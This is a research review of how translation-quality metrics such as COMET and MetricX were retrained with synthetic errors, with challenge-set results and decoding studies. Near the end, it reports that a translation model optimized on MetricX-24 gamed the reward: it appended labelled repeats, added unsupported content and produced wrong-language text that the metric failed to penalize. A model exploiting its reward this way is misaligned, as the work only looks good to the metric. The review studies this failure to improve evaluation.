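Retraining raised sensitivity tenfold, but it closed only about two fifths of the gap to beam search for numbers in translations into English, and about a sixth in translations into German. Given the rise in sensitivity, the gain should have been much larger. If wording moves the retrained metric's scores as much as it moved the original's, a candidate with one substituted digit should now beat an otherwise equally good rival about 1.4% of the time, down from 43%.

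Part of the discrepancy comes from the tests. The sensitivity analysis uses the same kinds of edits as the script that made the training examples, so it favours a metric that has learned to recognize those edits. Real samples also differ from each other in much more than one digit. The script's false alarms limit the F1 score too, and Amrhein and Sennrich report no manual check for the retrained version.

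The retrained versions still rank whole translation systems much as human raters do. Across 18 translation directions, their average correlation with human ratings changed by at most 0.006. This is weak reassurance, because the correlation barely changed even when the metric halved its deduction for an untranslated German sentence.

### Too few examples, or numbers that look alike

Amrhein and Sennrich take the incomplete repair as evidence against their first idea, that COMET's training data contained too few such errors. They suggest instead that XLM-RoBERTa, COMET's encoder, learns very similar vectors for different numbers and rare words before any training on ratings, and that later training can hardly undo this.

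They understate how well their tables support the idea about rare errors. With human translations as the support set, the version trained with a penalty of 0.8 deducted 0.657 on average for an error in a number, and more than 0.8 when the whole number was different. The encoder must therefore keep enough information to tell many numbers apart. The deduction for a single substituted digit was only 0.472 into English and 0.437 into German, so a narrower version of the encoder explanation is still possible, in which the encoder represents 1970 and 1980 as nearly the same but separates 65 from 400 quite well.

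The evidence cited for the encoder explanation is indirect. Pretrained language models are bad at filling the gap in sentences such as "A bird usually has [MASK] legs", but this tests whether a model has learned a fact, while a metric only has to detect that two sentences contain different numbers. Training on ratings can also change the encoder. *The Inside Story* (2023) found that COMET's vectors were better than those of unmodified XLM-RoBERTa at locating the words that annotators had marked as errors. It studied translation errors in general, so it doesn't show whether the same is true for digits.

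Amrhein and Sennrich also mention the possibility, which they leave for later work, that the human raters themselves let wrong numbers pass. If so, COMET learned from their ratings to penalize wrong numbers only slightly, and more data of the same kind would not help.

### SMAUG

Alves, Rei and colleagues (2022), in *Robust MT evaluation with Sentence-level Multilingual Augmentation*, went beyond numbers and names. Their program, SMAUG, puts critical errors into good translations, meaning errors that could mislead a reader about health, safety, law or money. It makes five kinds:

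- **Wrong name.** The program finds a name, blanks it out and has a language model called mT5 fill the gap. It can discard replacements that differ from the original by fewer than five characters.
- **Wrong number.** It replaces a number in the same way, but keeps small changes, since a moved comma can already be a critical error.
- **Negation.** It blanks out a verb, and a model trained for the purpose rewrites the sentence with a negation added or removed. A classifier then checks that the result contradicts the original.
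- **Inserted content.** mT5 fills up to three gaps between words, and the program requires a change of at least eight words.
- **Removed content.** The program deletes the text between two punctuation marks, though never the opening phrase, because translation systems seldom drop that.

The paper uses SMAUG to build a challenge set rather than to train a metric, despite the word "augmentation" in its name. The set has 632 examples, from Portuguese and Spanish into English and from English into Portuguese. In each example, the better translation comes from a translation system, and the worse one is the human reference with one critical error. People checked every example. A reference-based metric thus has to prefer a translation worded differently from the reference over a near-copy of it, as in the harder parts of ACES.

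The 2020 metrics COMET-20 and BLEURT ranked more than half of the pairs correctly for negation, insertion and removal, but did poorly on names and numbers. The metrics submitted to WMT 2022 did much better on all five, though the reference-based ones were still weakest on numbers. QE metrics did better than reference-based metrics on every kind of error. Alves and colleagues attribute this to the design of the test, because a metric that doesn't use a reference can't score a translation higher for overlapping with one.

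### Retraining COMET on SMAUG's errors

In *BLEU Meets COMET*, Glushkova, Zerva and Martins (2023) trained COMET on ratings from 2017 to 2020 and on examples with wrong names and numbers, which they generated with SMAUG and which made up 40 per cent of the data. For comparison, they tried to give COMET the strengths of older metrics. In one variant, a program aligned the translation with the reference, labelled every token as matching or not, and passed the labels to COMET as extra input.

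The table gives τ on the two challenge sets.

| Test | COMET | COMET with SMAUG examples | COMET with word labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACES: mistranslation | 0.186 | 0.255 | 0.189 |
| ACES: addition | 0.349 | 0.520 | 0.427 |
| ACES: omission | 0.704 | 0.706 | 0.666 |
| ACES: real-world knowledge | 0.195 | 0.202 | 0.162 |
| ACES: wrong language | 0.071 | 0.159 | 0.087 |
| ACES: untranslated | 0.709 | 0.580 | 0.686 |
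| DEMETR, average | 0.875 | 0.873 | 0.924 |

Wrong names and numbers count as mistranslations, a category in which the retrained COMET got 63 per cent of pairs right, up from 59. The category also includes many other errors, so COMET may have improved more on wrong names and numbers, the two kinds of error that SMAUG supplied. COMET improved most on additions, although none of the new examples contained an added phrase, and the paper does not explain why.

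The score for untranslated text fell. Amrhein and Sennrich's COMET also penalized copies of the source less after retraining. The two experiments used different synthetic examples and different tests but found a similar change, so it may be a regular side effect of training a metric to handle names and numbers. However, the untranslated examples in ACES include sentences with only a word or two left in the source language, which is a different error from copying the whole source.

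The synthetic examples did not improve results on DEMETR. The original COMET already ordered 94 per cent of DEMETR's pairs correctly, because the two translations in each pair differ by a single error. For the same reason, a weighted average of COMET, BLEU and chrF raised the DEMETR score to 0.903, although BLEU and chrF together had only 7 per cent of the weight. On the overall ACES score, the same average did no better than COMET alone.

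Glushkova and colleagues did not use any of these metrics in decoding. The word labels in particular might behave differently in decoding, because the alignment would mark every difference from another sample as a mismatch, including good paraphrases.

### COMET-22 and word-level training

According to Rei, de Souza and colleagues (2022) in *COMET-22*, the first released version of COMET designed to address critical errors was the one they entered at WMT 2022. Their reasons for this design included the wrong numbers and names in Amrhein and Sennrich's MBR output and reports that metrics fail on negation.

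One of the two models in COMET-22 also learned from MQM ratings. It predicts a score for the sentence and labels each token of the translation OK or BAD according to the errors that professional raters marked. The labels show the network where the errors are, which a sentence rating cannot do. The developers added no synthetic errors.

From the labels, COMET-22 calculates one of the five scores that it averages:

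$$\hat y_{\text{tags}} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of BAD tokens}}{\text{number of tokens}}$$

If one token out of 30 is wrong, this score is 0.967, whether the token is the year in a contract or a misplaced article. The formula makes errors visible but doesn't weight them by severity.

On SMAUG, COMET-22 was right on all the negation pairs, over 86 per cent of the wrong names and over 65 per cent of the wrong numbers. Rei and colleagues reported a gain of about 30 per cent over two of the previous year's best metrics. COMET-20 and COMET-21, its predecessors trained on DA and MQM ratings, had performed about as badly as BLEURT. The perfect negation score is based on 98 pairs, all translated into English from Spanish or Portuguese. All five of SMAUG's developers also worked on COMET-22, but an independent team found that it scored much higher than COMET-20 on ACES for wrong numbers, names and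 similar errors.

When COMET-22's components were scored separately on SMAUG, the model trained only on DA ratings did worst, and the word-labelling model did best when it was given the source without the reference. CometKiwi, the QE entry of the same year, beat COMET-22, but its DA-trained component did about as well as the whole and better than its word-labelling component. Ignoring the reference therefore accounts for at least part of the improvement, and it helps partly because SMAUG contains near-copies of the reference.

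### The version that users received

In March 2023, Unbabel (2023) released version 2.0 of the COMET software and changed its default metric to wmt22-comet-da. The announcement describes a single model, built on XLM-RoBERTa and trained on more data than before. It appears to be only the DA-trained half of COMET-22. If so, the default lacks the word-labelling half, which was designed for critical errors, and this would also explain the drop in COMET-22's ACES results between 2022 and 2023. Unbabel reports better correlation with human ratings across subject areas and languages, but gives no results for particular kinds of error.

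COMET scores can also depend on the version of the software that computes them. Zouhar and colleagues ran the same wmt22-comet-da model under two versions of Unbabel's package. With the newer version, one system's average score rose from 0.796 to 0.837 for English–German and fell from 0.911 to 0.862 for English–Chinese. They also found papers that do not identify the COMET model they used. A reported gain of a few hundredths between "COMET-20" and "COMET-22" may therefore have nothing to do with the metric.

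### CometKiwi and the detection of critical errors

CometKiwi also entered a WMT task on detecting translations with critical errors. The WMT organizers had found that a baseline did very well when trained on errors generated the same way as those in the test, while a QE system trained on DA ratings struggled. They therefore asked for systems trained only on quality ratings. The same risk applies to every repair that uses synthetic examples, because a network can learn to recognize patterns left by the program that damages the text instead of learning to compare meanings.

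Rei and colleagues entered a model trained on DA ratings and not on critical errors. They report the best results for almost all language pairs across that year's three QE tasks, including critical error detection. The ranking shows that the model did better than its competitors, but not how many critical errors it caught.

The next version was mainly larger. In *Scaling up COMETKIWI*, Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) report gains of up to 10 points in correlation with human ratings over the 2022 model. But in the 2023 ACES results, the largest CometKiwi was better than the baseline CometKiwi at real-world knowledge and worse at detecting omissions and additions.

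### xCOMET and synthetic hallucinations

xCOMET combines word-level training with synthetic examples. Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023), in *xCOMET*, point out that MQM data contains very few critical errors and that metrics may therefore handle them badly. They added DEMETR to the training data, along with three kinds of synthetic hallucination. In one, a random sentence replaces the translation. In another, the replacement is unrelated but resembles the source in meaning, which makes it harder to detect. In the last, a phrase of two to four words repeats up to ten times.

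Training began with about a million DA ratings and continued with 176,000 MQM examples, at first mostly on the word labels. The labels now include severity (minor, major or critical), and xCOMET converts them into a score much as MQM does:

$$\hat y_{\text{MQM}} = \frac{25 - (\text{minor} + 5 \times \text{major} + 10 \times \text{critical})}{25}$$

This score has a weight of 2/9 in the final result, and the rest comes from three direct predictions of quality. If xCOMET labels a wrong year as critical, the final score falls by at least 0.4 × 2/9, or about 0.09, even if the error doesn't affect the other predictions. A major error lowers it by about 0.04. Weighting errors by severity corrects the weakness of COMET-22's formula, which gave every wrong token the same weight. The deduction depends on xCOMET's label, however, and is zero if xCOMET marks no error.

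Guerreiro and colleagues report that xCOMET identified the vast majority of localized critical errors and hallucinations in their own stress tests. The ACES results are less favourable for smaller inventions, since XCOMET-XXL did worse than COMET-22 on both additions and omissions. The synthetic hallucinations used in training may explain part of this result. They are extreme cases, so a metric can learn from them to reject an unrelated sentence without learning to reject one that is accurate except for an invented clause.

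### Test results and chosen translations

Rei and colleagues tested COMET-22 on SMAUG and against human ratings. Unlike Amrhein and Sennrich, they did not count the errors in translations that the metric chose in MBR decoding. Unbabel's announcement claims that MBR decoding, alone or after reranking, could cut severe errors by up to 40 per cent, but that figure comes from the earlier *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* and covers severe errors of all kinds.

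For the newer versions, the human ratings collected by Kovacs and colleagues come closest to repeating the original probe. In English–German and Chinese–English, the translations chosen with COMET-22 and XCOMET-XXL had higher accuracy penalties than greedy translations. But the ratings don't separate wrong numbers and names from other accuracy errors, so they don't show whether the newer versions got better at detecting them. Amrhein and Sennrich published their code, and repeating their count with a newer utility function would be more informative than another challenge set.

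In the table, "MBR" marks results from translations that the metric itself selected. Percentages after SMAUG and ACES show how many pairs the metric ranked in the right order, where 50% is chance.

| Version | Numbers | Names | Negation | Omission | Hallucinated content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wmt20-comet-da | MBR: 7.2% wrong | MBR: F1 below chrF++ in both directions | SMAUG: above 50% | ACES: 90% | ACES additions: 72% |
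| The same, retrained with penalty 0.8 | MBR: F1 up 2.3 and 1.0 points | MBR: F1 up 1.2 and 6.3 points | No test | No test | Deduction for an unrelated sentence almost unchanged |
| COMET with SMAUG examples | ACES mistranslations of all kinds: 59% to 63% | Included under numbers | No separate result | ACES: unchanged at 85% | ACES additions: 67% to 76% |
| wmt21-comet-mqm | MBR: 16.6% wrong | MBR: lowest F1 of the metrics tested | SMAUG: no clear gain over 2020 | SMAUG: no clear gain | SMAUG: no clear gain |
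| COMET-22, both models | SMAUG: over 65% | SMAUG: over 86% | SMAUG: 100% | ACES: 90% | ACES additions: 67% |
| wmt22-comet-da, the released default | Correlations only | Correlations only | Correlations only | Correlations only | Unrelated sentences still score 0.33 to 0.43 |
| CometKiwi (2022) | SMAUG: over 65% | SMAUG: over 86% | SMAUG: 100% | ACES: 92% | ACES additions: 68% |
| XCOMET-XXL | Developers' stress tests: most errors found | Developers' stress tests: most errors found | Developers' stress tests: most errors found | ACES: 71% | Developers' stress tests: most found; ACES additions: 44% |

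## What successive versions of MetricX repaired

*MetricX-23* (Juraska, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2023) reports an early fault that Google's developers found in MetricX. They scored a machine translation and a copy of the human reference, both against that reference. The copy should always score higher, but a model trained on DA ratings ranked it first only 31 per cent of the time. Models trained on MQM ratings did so 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

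### Copies of the reference and empty strings

To correct this, they made two sets of just over 180,000 synthetic examples each. One set used the reference as the translation and gave it the best possible score, and the other used an empty string and gave it the worst. They used only a small part of each set, equal to 1 per cent of the DA ratings (about 10,000 examples) or 2 per cent of the MQM ratings (about 2,000).

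MetricX trains first on DA ratings and then on MQM ratings, so the examples could go into either stage. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the resulting models ranked the copy above the machine translation.

| | No synthetic examples with the MQM ratings | Synthetic examples with the MQM ratings |
|---|---|---|
| **No synthetic examples with the DA ratings** | 46.20 | 91.93 |
| **Synthetic examples with the DA ratings** | 82.03 | 97.53 |

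The synthetic examples worked better in the MQM stage than in the earlier DA stage. A model that saw them only in the DA stage reached 91.03 per cent at the end of that stage, then fell to 82.03 per cent after training on plain MQM ratings, so further training on ordinary ratings can undo part of such a repair. The version Google entered at WMT 2023 had synthetic examples only in the MQM stage, because the developers did not try using them in both stages until after the deadline.

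The paper also explains why the reference-based MetricX-23 failed the ACES tests with ambiguous references: it does not receive the source sentence at all.

### Seven kinds of synthetic example

For MetricX-24, Juraska and colleagues extended the synthetic data to seven kinds of example. Google had already used all seven in 2023, but not in one model. It trained the models it released publicly that year on more kinds of bad translation than it used for its WMT entry. Google's *MetricX-23* page for the public models describes how six of the kinds were made, and the seventh, empty strings, comes from the WMT entry. The scores below are from the 2023 models, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst).

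| Kind of example | How the developers made it | Assigned score |
|---|---|---|
| Empty translation | An empty string | 25 |
| Gibberish | Random words from the reference vocabulary, about as many as in the reference | 25 |
| Unrelated text | The reference for a different sentence of similar length | 25 |
| Under-translation | A translation with one sentence removed, or with some of the words cut from the end | 25 |
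| Duplication | A translation written twice, with a space in between | 25 |
| Missing punctuation | The reference without its final punctuation mark | Slightly worse than 0 |
| Copy of the reference | The reference, unchanged | 0 |

In the public MetricX-23 models, each kind made up between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the examples in the DA stage and about 0.05 per cent in the MQM stage. The WMT entry had about 114,000 MQM ratings for training, of which 0.05 per cent would be fewer than 60 examples of each kind. MetricX-24 also used a small proportion in both stages. Juraska and colleagues built the duplication examples for it but left them out of the final training.

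The scores are crude. A passage missing one sentence out of five gets the same 25 as gibberish, whereas a professional rater who marked the gap as one major error would give it 5. Such examples can teach a metric that missing text is bad, but they teach it little about how bad.

Adding these examples had almost no effect on agreement with human raters. On 2022 data, the public MetricX-23 agreed with the raters on about 61.9 per cent of English–German translation pairs, and the WMT entry on about 62.1 per cent. For Chinese–English, the figures were 55.1 and 54.8 per cent. A developer could not tell from these figures alone which model had been trained on examples of under-translation.

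*MetricX-24 (XXL)*, Google's page for the largest public MetricX-24 model, describes one more kind of training example, which was not ready in time for WMT. These examples are perfect translations of passages with several sentences, and Google added them to reduce the model's bias against long translations of long texts. The bias seems to remain, because Zhang and colleagues still found it in MetricX-24. They tested three sizes of the model, the same number that Google released, so they probably used the public versions, which include the extra examples.

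### Accuracy before and after

Juraska and colleagues tested MetricX-24 on pairs of translations in which one was clearly better. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each version ranked correctly. The MetricX-23 in the table is the WMT entry, which was trained only on copies and empty strings.

| Kind of pair | MetricX-23 | MetricX-24-Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Under-translation | 57.75 | 96.25 |
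| Duplication | 38.14 | 99.43 |
| Unrelated text | 88.14 | 98.71 |
| Missing punctuation | 66.01 | 82.35 |
| Copy of the reference | 94.00 | 75.14 |

MetricX-23 did little better than chance at detecting that part of a translation was missing, and more than half the time it did not score a translation higher than the same text written twice. MetricX-24 almost always gets both right. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 400 pairs for under-translation, 153 for punctuation and 700 for each of the others. If those are the sizes, even the gain on punctuation (25 more correct pairs) is too large to be explained by chance in which pairs were chosen.

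Users who moved from the public MetricX-23 to MetricX-24 probably saw smaller gains, because the public model's training data already included examples of most of these errors.

### Synthetic examples or DA ratings

MetricX-24 also mixes DA ratings into the second stage, where MetricX-23 used only MQM ratings, and it can take both the source and the reference as input.

Duplication shows the effect of the other changes most clearly, because the final MetricX-24 had no doubled translations among its synthetic training examples. Its accuracy on duplication still rose by 61 points, so the gain must come from the DA ratings, the other synthetic examples or the new input. The DA ratings are a plausible source because they go back to 2015 and cover many weak systems whose output probably contained more repetition than recent output does.

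The ACES results suggest the same for missing content, since MetricX XXL became worse at detecting omissions when Google added MQM ratings to its DA training data. Putting DA ratings back into the second stage should therefore recover some accuracy on omissions even without synthetic examples. It is unclear how much of the 38.5-point gain on under-translation comes from the DA ratings, because the synthetic examples also target that error.

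The same change also seems to have caused the fall on copies of the reference. Training on DA ratings alone produced the model that preferred the copy only 31 per cent of the time, so a second stage with more DA ratings should push the metric back towards that behaviour. Having fewer copies in the training data may also have contributed, since the WMT entry used copies equal to 2 per cent of the MQM ratings, forty times the share in the public MetricX-23 models.

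The fall matters less than its size suggests. MetricX-24 takes the source as input, and a machine translation is sometimes better than the human one, as the raters in the study by Kovacs and colleagues found. A metric trained on such ratings may be right to score a machine translation above a copy of the reference, although 25 per cent is a high rate.

### Why high accuracy proves less than it seems

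Google built the test pairs by the same rules as the training examples, so a metric that scores well on them may still miss real errors. A script that cuts words from the end of a translation usually leaves a sentence that breaks off in the middle. A metric can learn to give such sentences low scores without detecting that part of the source is missing. The ACES translations with omissions are complete sentences, so running MetricX-24 on them would be a better test.

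A metric can do well on a test for duplication and still miss it in the output of a model optimized for that metric. MetricX-24 ranks 99.43 per cent of the doubled translations in Google's test correctly, but it hardly penalized the doubled output of the small translation model that Liu and colleagues trained on it. The likely reason is that Google's test joins the two copies with a space, while the trained model put a label between them, so its output resembles a translation followed by its reference. Training on the metric produced a form of duplication that someone writing a rule for duplicates would be unlikely to think of.

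Duplication is also the synthetic category closest to invented content, but it isn't very close, because doubling a sentence adds no new claim. MetricX-23 did no better than chance on the unsupported phrases in ACES, and none of the seven recipes addresses that error directly.

The seven kinds also don't include a wrong number, a wrong name or a lost negation. *DEMETR* would have been a suitable test for these. Its name errors replace one person, place or organization with another of the same type, and its number errors stay within a plausible range, such as 1 to 12 for months. But Juraska, Finkelstein and colleagues used DEMETR only for the copy test, so their paper has no scores for those errors. When Google extended the synthetic data, it replaced DEMETR with its own test set because DEMETR no longer covered the failures Google wanted to measure.

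The best available figures for MetricX therefore come from ACES, and they show no steady progress. Compared with the 2022 MetricX XXL trained on DA and MQM ratings, MetricX-23 did slightly worse on wrong numbers and names and slightly better on the group that contains antonyms.

Juraska and colleagues ran each MetricX-24 experiment with a single random seed. For MetricX-23, they had repeated most experiments three times, and the standard deviation across runs was at most 0.82 points for agreement about pairs of translations but as high as 4.67 for some system-level correlations. Chance variation of that size can't explain a gain of 38 points, but it can easily explain the differences of a point or two between training recipes that developers use to choose how many synthetic examples to include.

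### MetricX-25

MetricX-25 appears to be the latest version. According to Juraska and colleagues, it keeps the synthetic examples of MetricX-24 and changes the input in several ways, some of which relate to failures that other researchers had found.

The largest gap concerns translations into the wrong language. The input to earlier versions of MetricX did not specify which language the user wanted. MetricX-25 receives the names of both languages, with the country where it matters, as in the label "English (United Kingdom) translation". The developers added these labels to solve a nearly opposite problem. They wanted the metric to recognize when part of a text should stay untranslated, and not to mistake a translation between two dialects for an untranslated copy. The labels could still help with wrong-language output, since the model can now compare the label with the text, but whether it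 learned to do so depends on the training data. None of the seven kinds of synthetic examples pairs a fluent translation with the wrong language label, and the ordinary ratings probably contain few such cases.

MetricX-25 also encloses the source, the translation and the reference in separate pairs of backticks, because WMT's segments can now run to several paragraphs. This might block the trick of writing the translation twice, since both copies would sit inside the translation's backticks. But MetricX-25 still uses a single model to score with or without a reference, which Liu and colleagues blamed for the trick.

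Another change might fix the underuse of the source. Every example in MetricX-25's second training stage includes the source, because the MQM raters had judged the translations against it, without a reference. An ambiguous reference should therefore mislead MetricX-25 less often than it misled MetricX-23. The ACES pairs on "since" and on the female baker would be a quick way to check this.

Removing the limit on scores in MetricX-25 could do harm. Earlier versions limited scores to 25, but professional raters now judge long segments, on which penalties can exceed that number. The synthetic examples keep their fixed scores, including 25 for an unrelated text. A complete translation of a long passage with six major errors gets 30 penalty points, so it is labeled as worse than an unrelated text. Juraska and colleagues point out this mismatch but consider 25 reasonable because most synthetic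 examples are single sentences. They report no separate result for long passages.

They do report agreement with human raters on 2024 data. The table gives the accuracy of the main models when they are given both the source and the reference.

| Language pair | Segments, MetricX-24 | Segments, MetricX-25 | Systems, MetricX-24 | Systems, MetricX-25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 53.20 | 55.45 | 87.40 | 85.82 |
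| English–Spanish | 68.50 | 69.14 | 79.90 | 77.00 |
| Japanese–Chinese | 53.90 | 57.72 | 89.70 | 92.00 |

MetricX-25 agrees better with raters about individual segments, but the margin for Spanish is tiny and each experiment again used one seed. The paper reports no new results for under-translation, duplication or the other tests from 2024, so the low accuracy on copies of the reference may have risen or fallen.

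The WMT 2025 results do not settle these questions either. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* compares 48 systems, including MetricX-25, and reports that current evaluation systems remain susceptible to fluent text with irrelevant content. Google's synthetic examples target this among other errors, but the finding concerns the field as a whole. In the segment-level ranking, the top three groups went to YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore, none of which needs human ratings for training. The organizers call this surprising and ask for more analysis.

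### A model that marks the errors

Google entered GemSpanEval alongside MetricX-25 at WMT 2025, in the part of the competition where systems identify individual errors. GemSpanEval is a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model trained on errors marked by professional raters. For each error, it outputs the wrong words, a severity and a category. If those words occur more than once in the translation, it also quotes the surrounding words so that a program can locate the error.

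Such a model could in principle show whether a metric has detected a wrong year, which a single score can't do, but its accuracy is still low. The test uses an F1 score from 0 to 100 to measure how closely the characters the model marks match those marked by human raters, with partial credit when the severity is wrong. GemSpanEval averaged 20.27 over three language pairs and XCOMET-XXL averaged 20.46. For Japanese to Chinese, Gemma 3 without special training scored 28.42, higher than both. Juraska and colleagues think the task depends heavily on the habits of individual raters, which differ between years and languages.

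The score also excludes omissions, because the WMT test only counts marks in the translation. GemSpanEval can report omissions by quoting the source text missing from the translation. Two models with the same F1 could therefore differ greatly in how much missing content they detect. WMT (2026) has since added a task in which metrics give a yes-or-no judgment of whether a translation is free of errors. A metric that overlooks one wrong digit gets this judgment wrong, even if the error would have lowered a score only slightly.

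### Decoding with the newer versions

Better detection of omissions should lead to fewer omissions in the translations that a metric selects. The closest test of this with human ratings comes from Kovacs and colleagues, who found more accuracy errors in translations chosen with MetricX-23 than in greedy ones. Their MetricX scores start at 0 and rise with each error, like those of the public models, so they probably used a version already trained on examples of under-translation and duplication. If so, those examples did not prevent the loss of accuracy, though the ratings don't separate omissions from other accuracy errors.

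The evidence for MetricX-24 is less direct but no more encouraging. Liu and colleagues found that their models added content when trained on it, and they needed a separate word-alignment score to reduce these additions.

Developers already use MetricX-24 to select training data. *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes how Google did this for its open translation models. For each language pair, Google translated a million source segments twice with Gemini 2.5 Flash, once greedily and once by sampling, and kept the segments where MetricX-24 in QE mode rated the sample better than the greedy translation by the widest margin. It then drew 128 samples for each remaining segment and kept the one the same metric rated best, which gave up to 10,000 examples.

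The first filter picks out segments whose greedy translation is poor, as intended. It also picks out segments where the metric overrates the sample, and because it keeps only around one in a hundred, it favours the largest overestimates. If MetricX-24 does not penalize unsupported phrases, some will end up in the training data, and the new model will learn to write them. Human raters could test this by counting the omissions and additions in the selected samples and in the greedy translations of the same segments. This would repeat the comparison by Kovacs and colleagues, which also used 128 samples, on a newer metric and a stronger translation system.

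In the last table, percentages are pairs ranked correctly, and "own test" marks the tests that Google built with its synthetic recipes.

| Version | Wrong numbers, names and other words | Antonyms and other real-world knowledge | Omission | Added or repeated text | Unrelated text | Wrong language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-23, WMT entry | ACES: 83% | ACES: 88% | ACES: 78%; own test: 58% | ACES additions: 49%; own test, duplication: 38% | Own test: 88% | ACES: 26% |
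| MetricX-23-QE, WMT entry | ACES: 80% | ACES: 83% | ACES: 84% | ACES additions: 52% | No result | ACES: 15% |
| MetricX-23, public models | No synthetic examples | No synthetic examples | Synthetic examples added, no accuracy given | Duplicates added, no accuracy given | Synthetic examples added, no accuracy given | No synthetic examples |
| MetricX-24 | No result | No result | Own test: 96% | Own test, duplication: 99%; as a reward, allowed additions and labelled repeats | Own test: 99% | As a reward, 92% of one model's output |
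| MetricX-25 | No result | No result | Not retested | Not retested | Not retested | Language labels added, no test |
| GemSpanEval | One F1 for all errors | One F1 for all errors | Not counted in the WMT score | One F1 for all errors | One F1 for all errors | No result |
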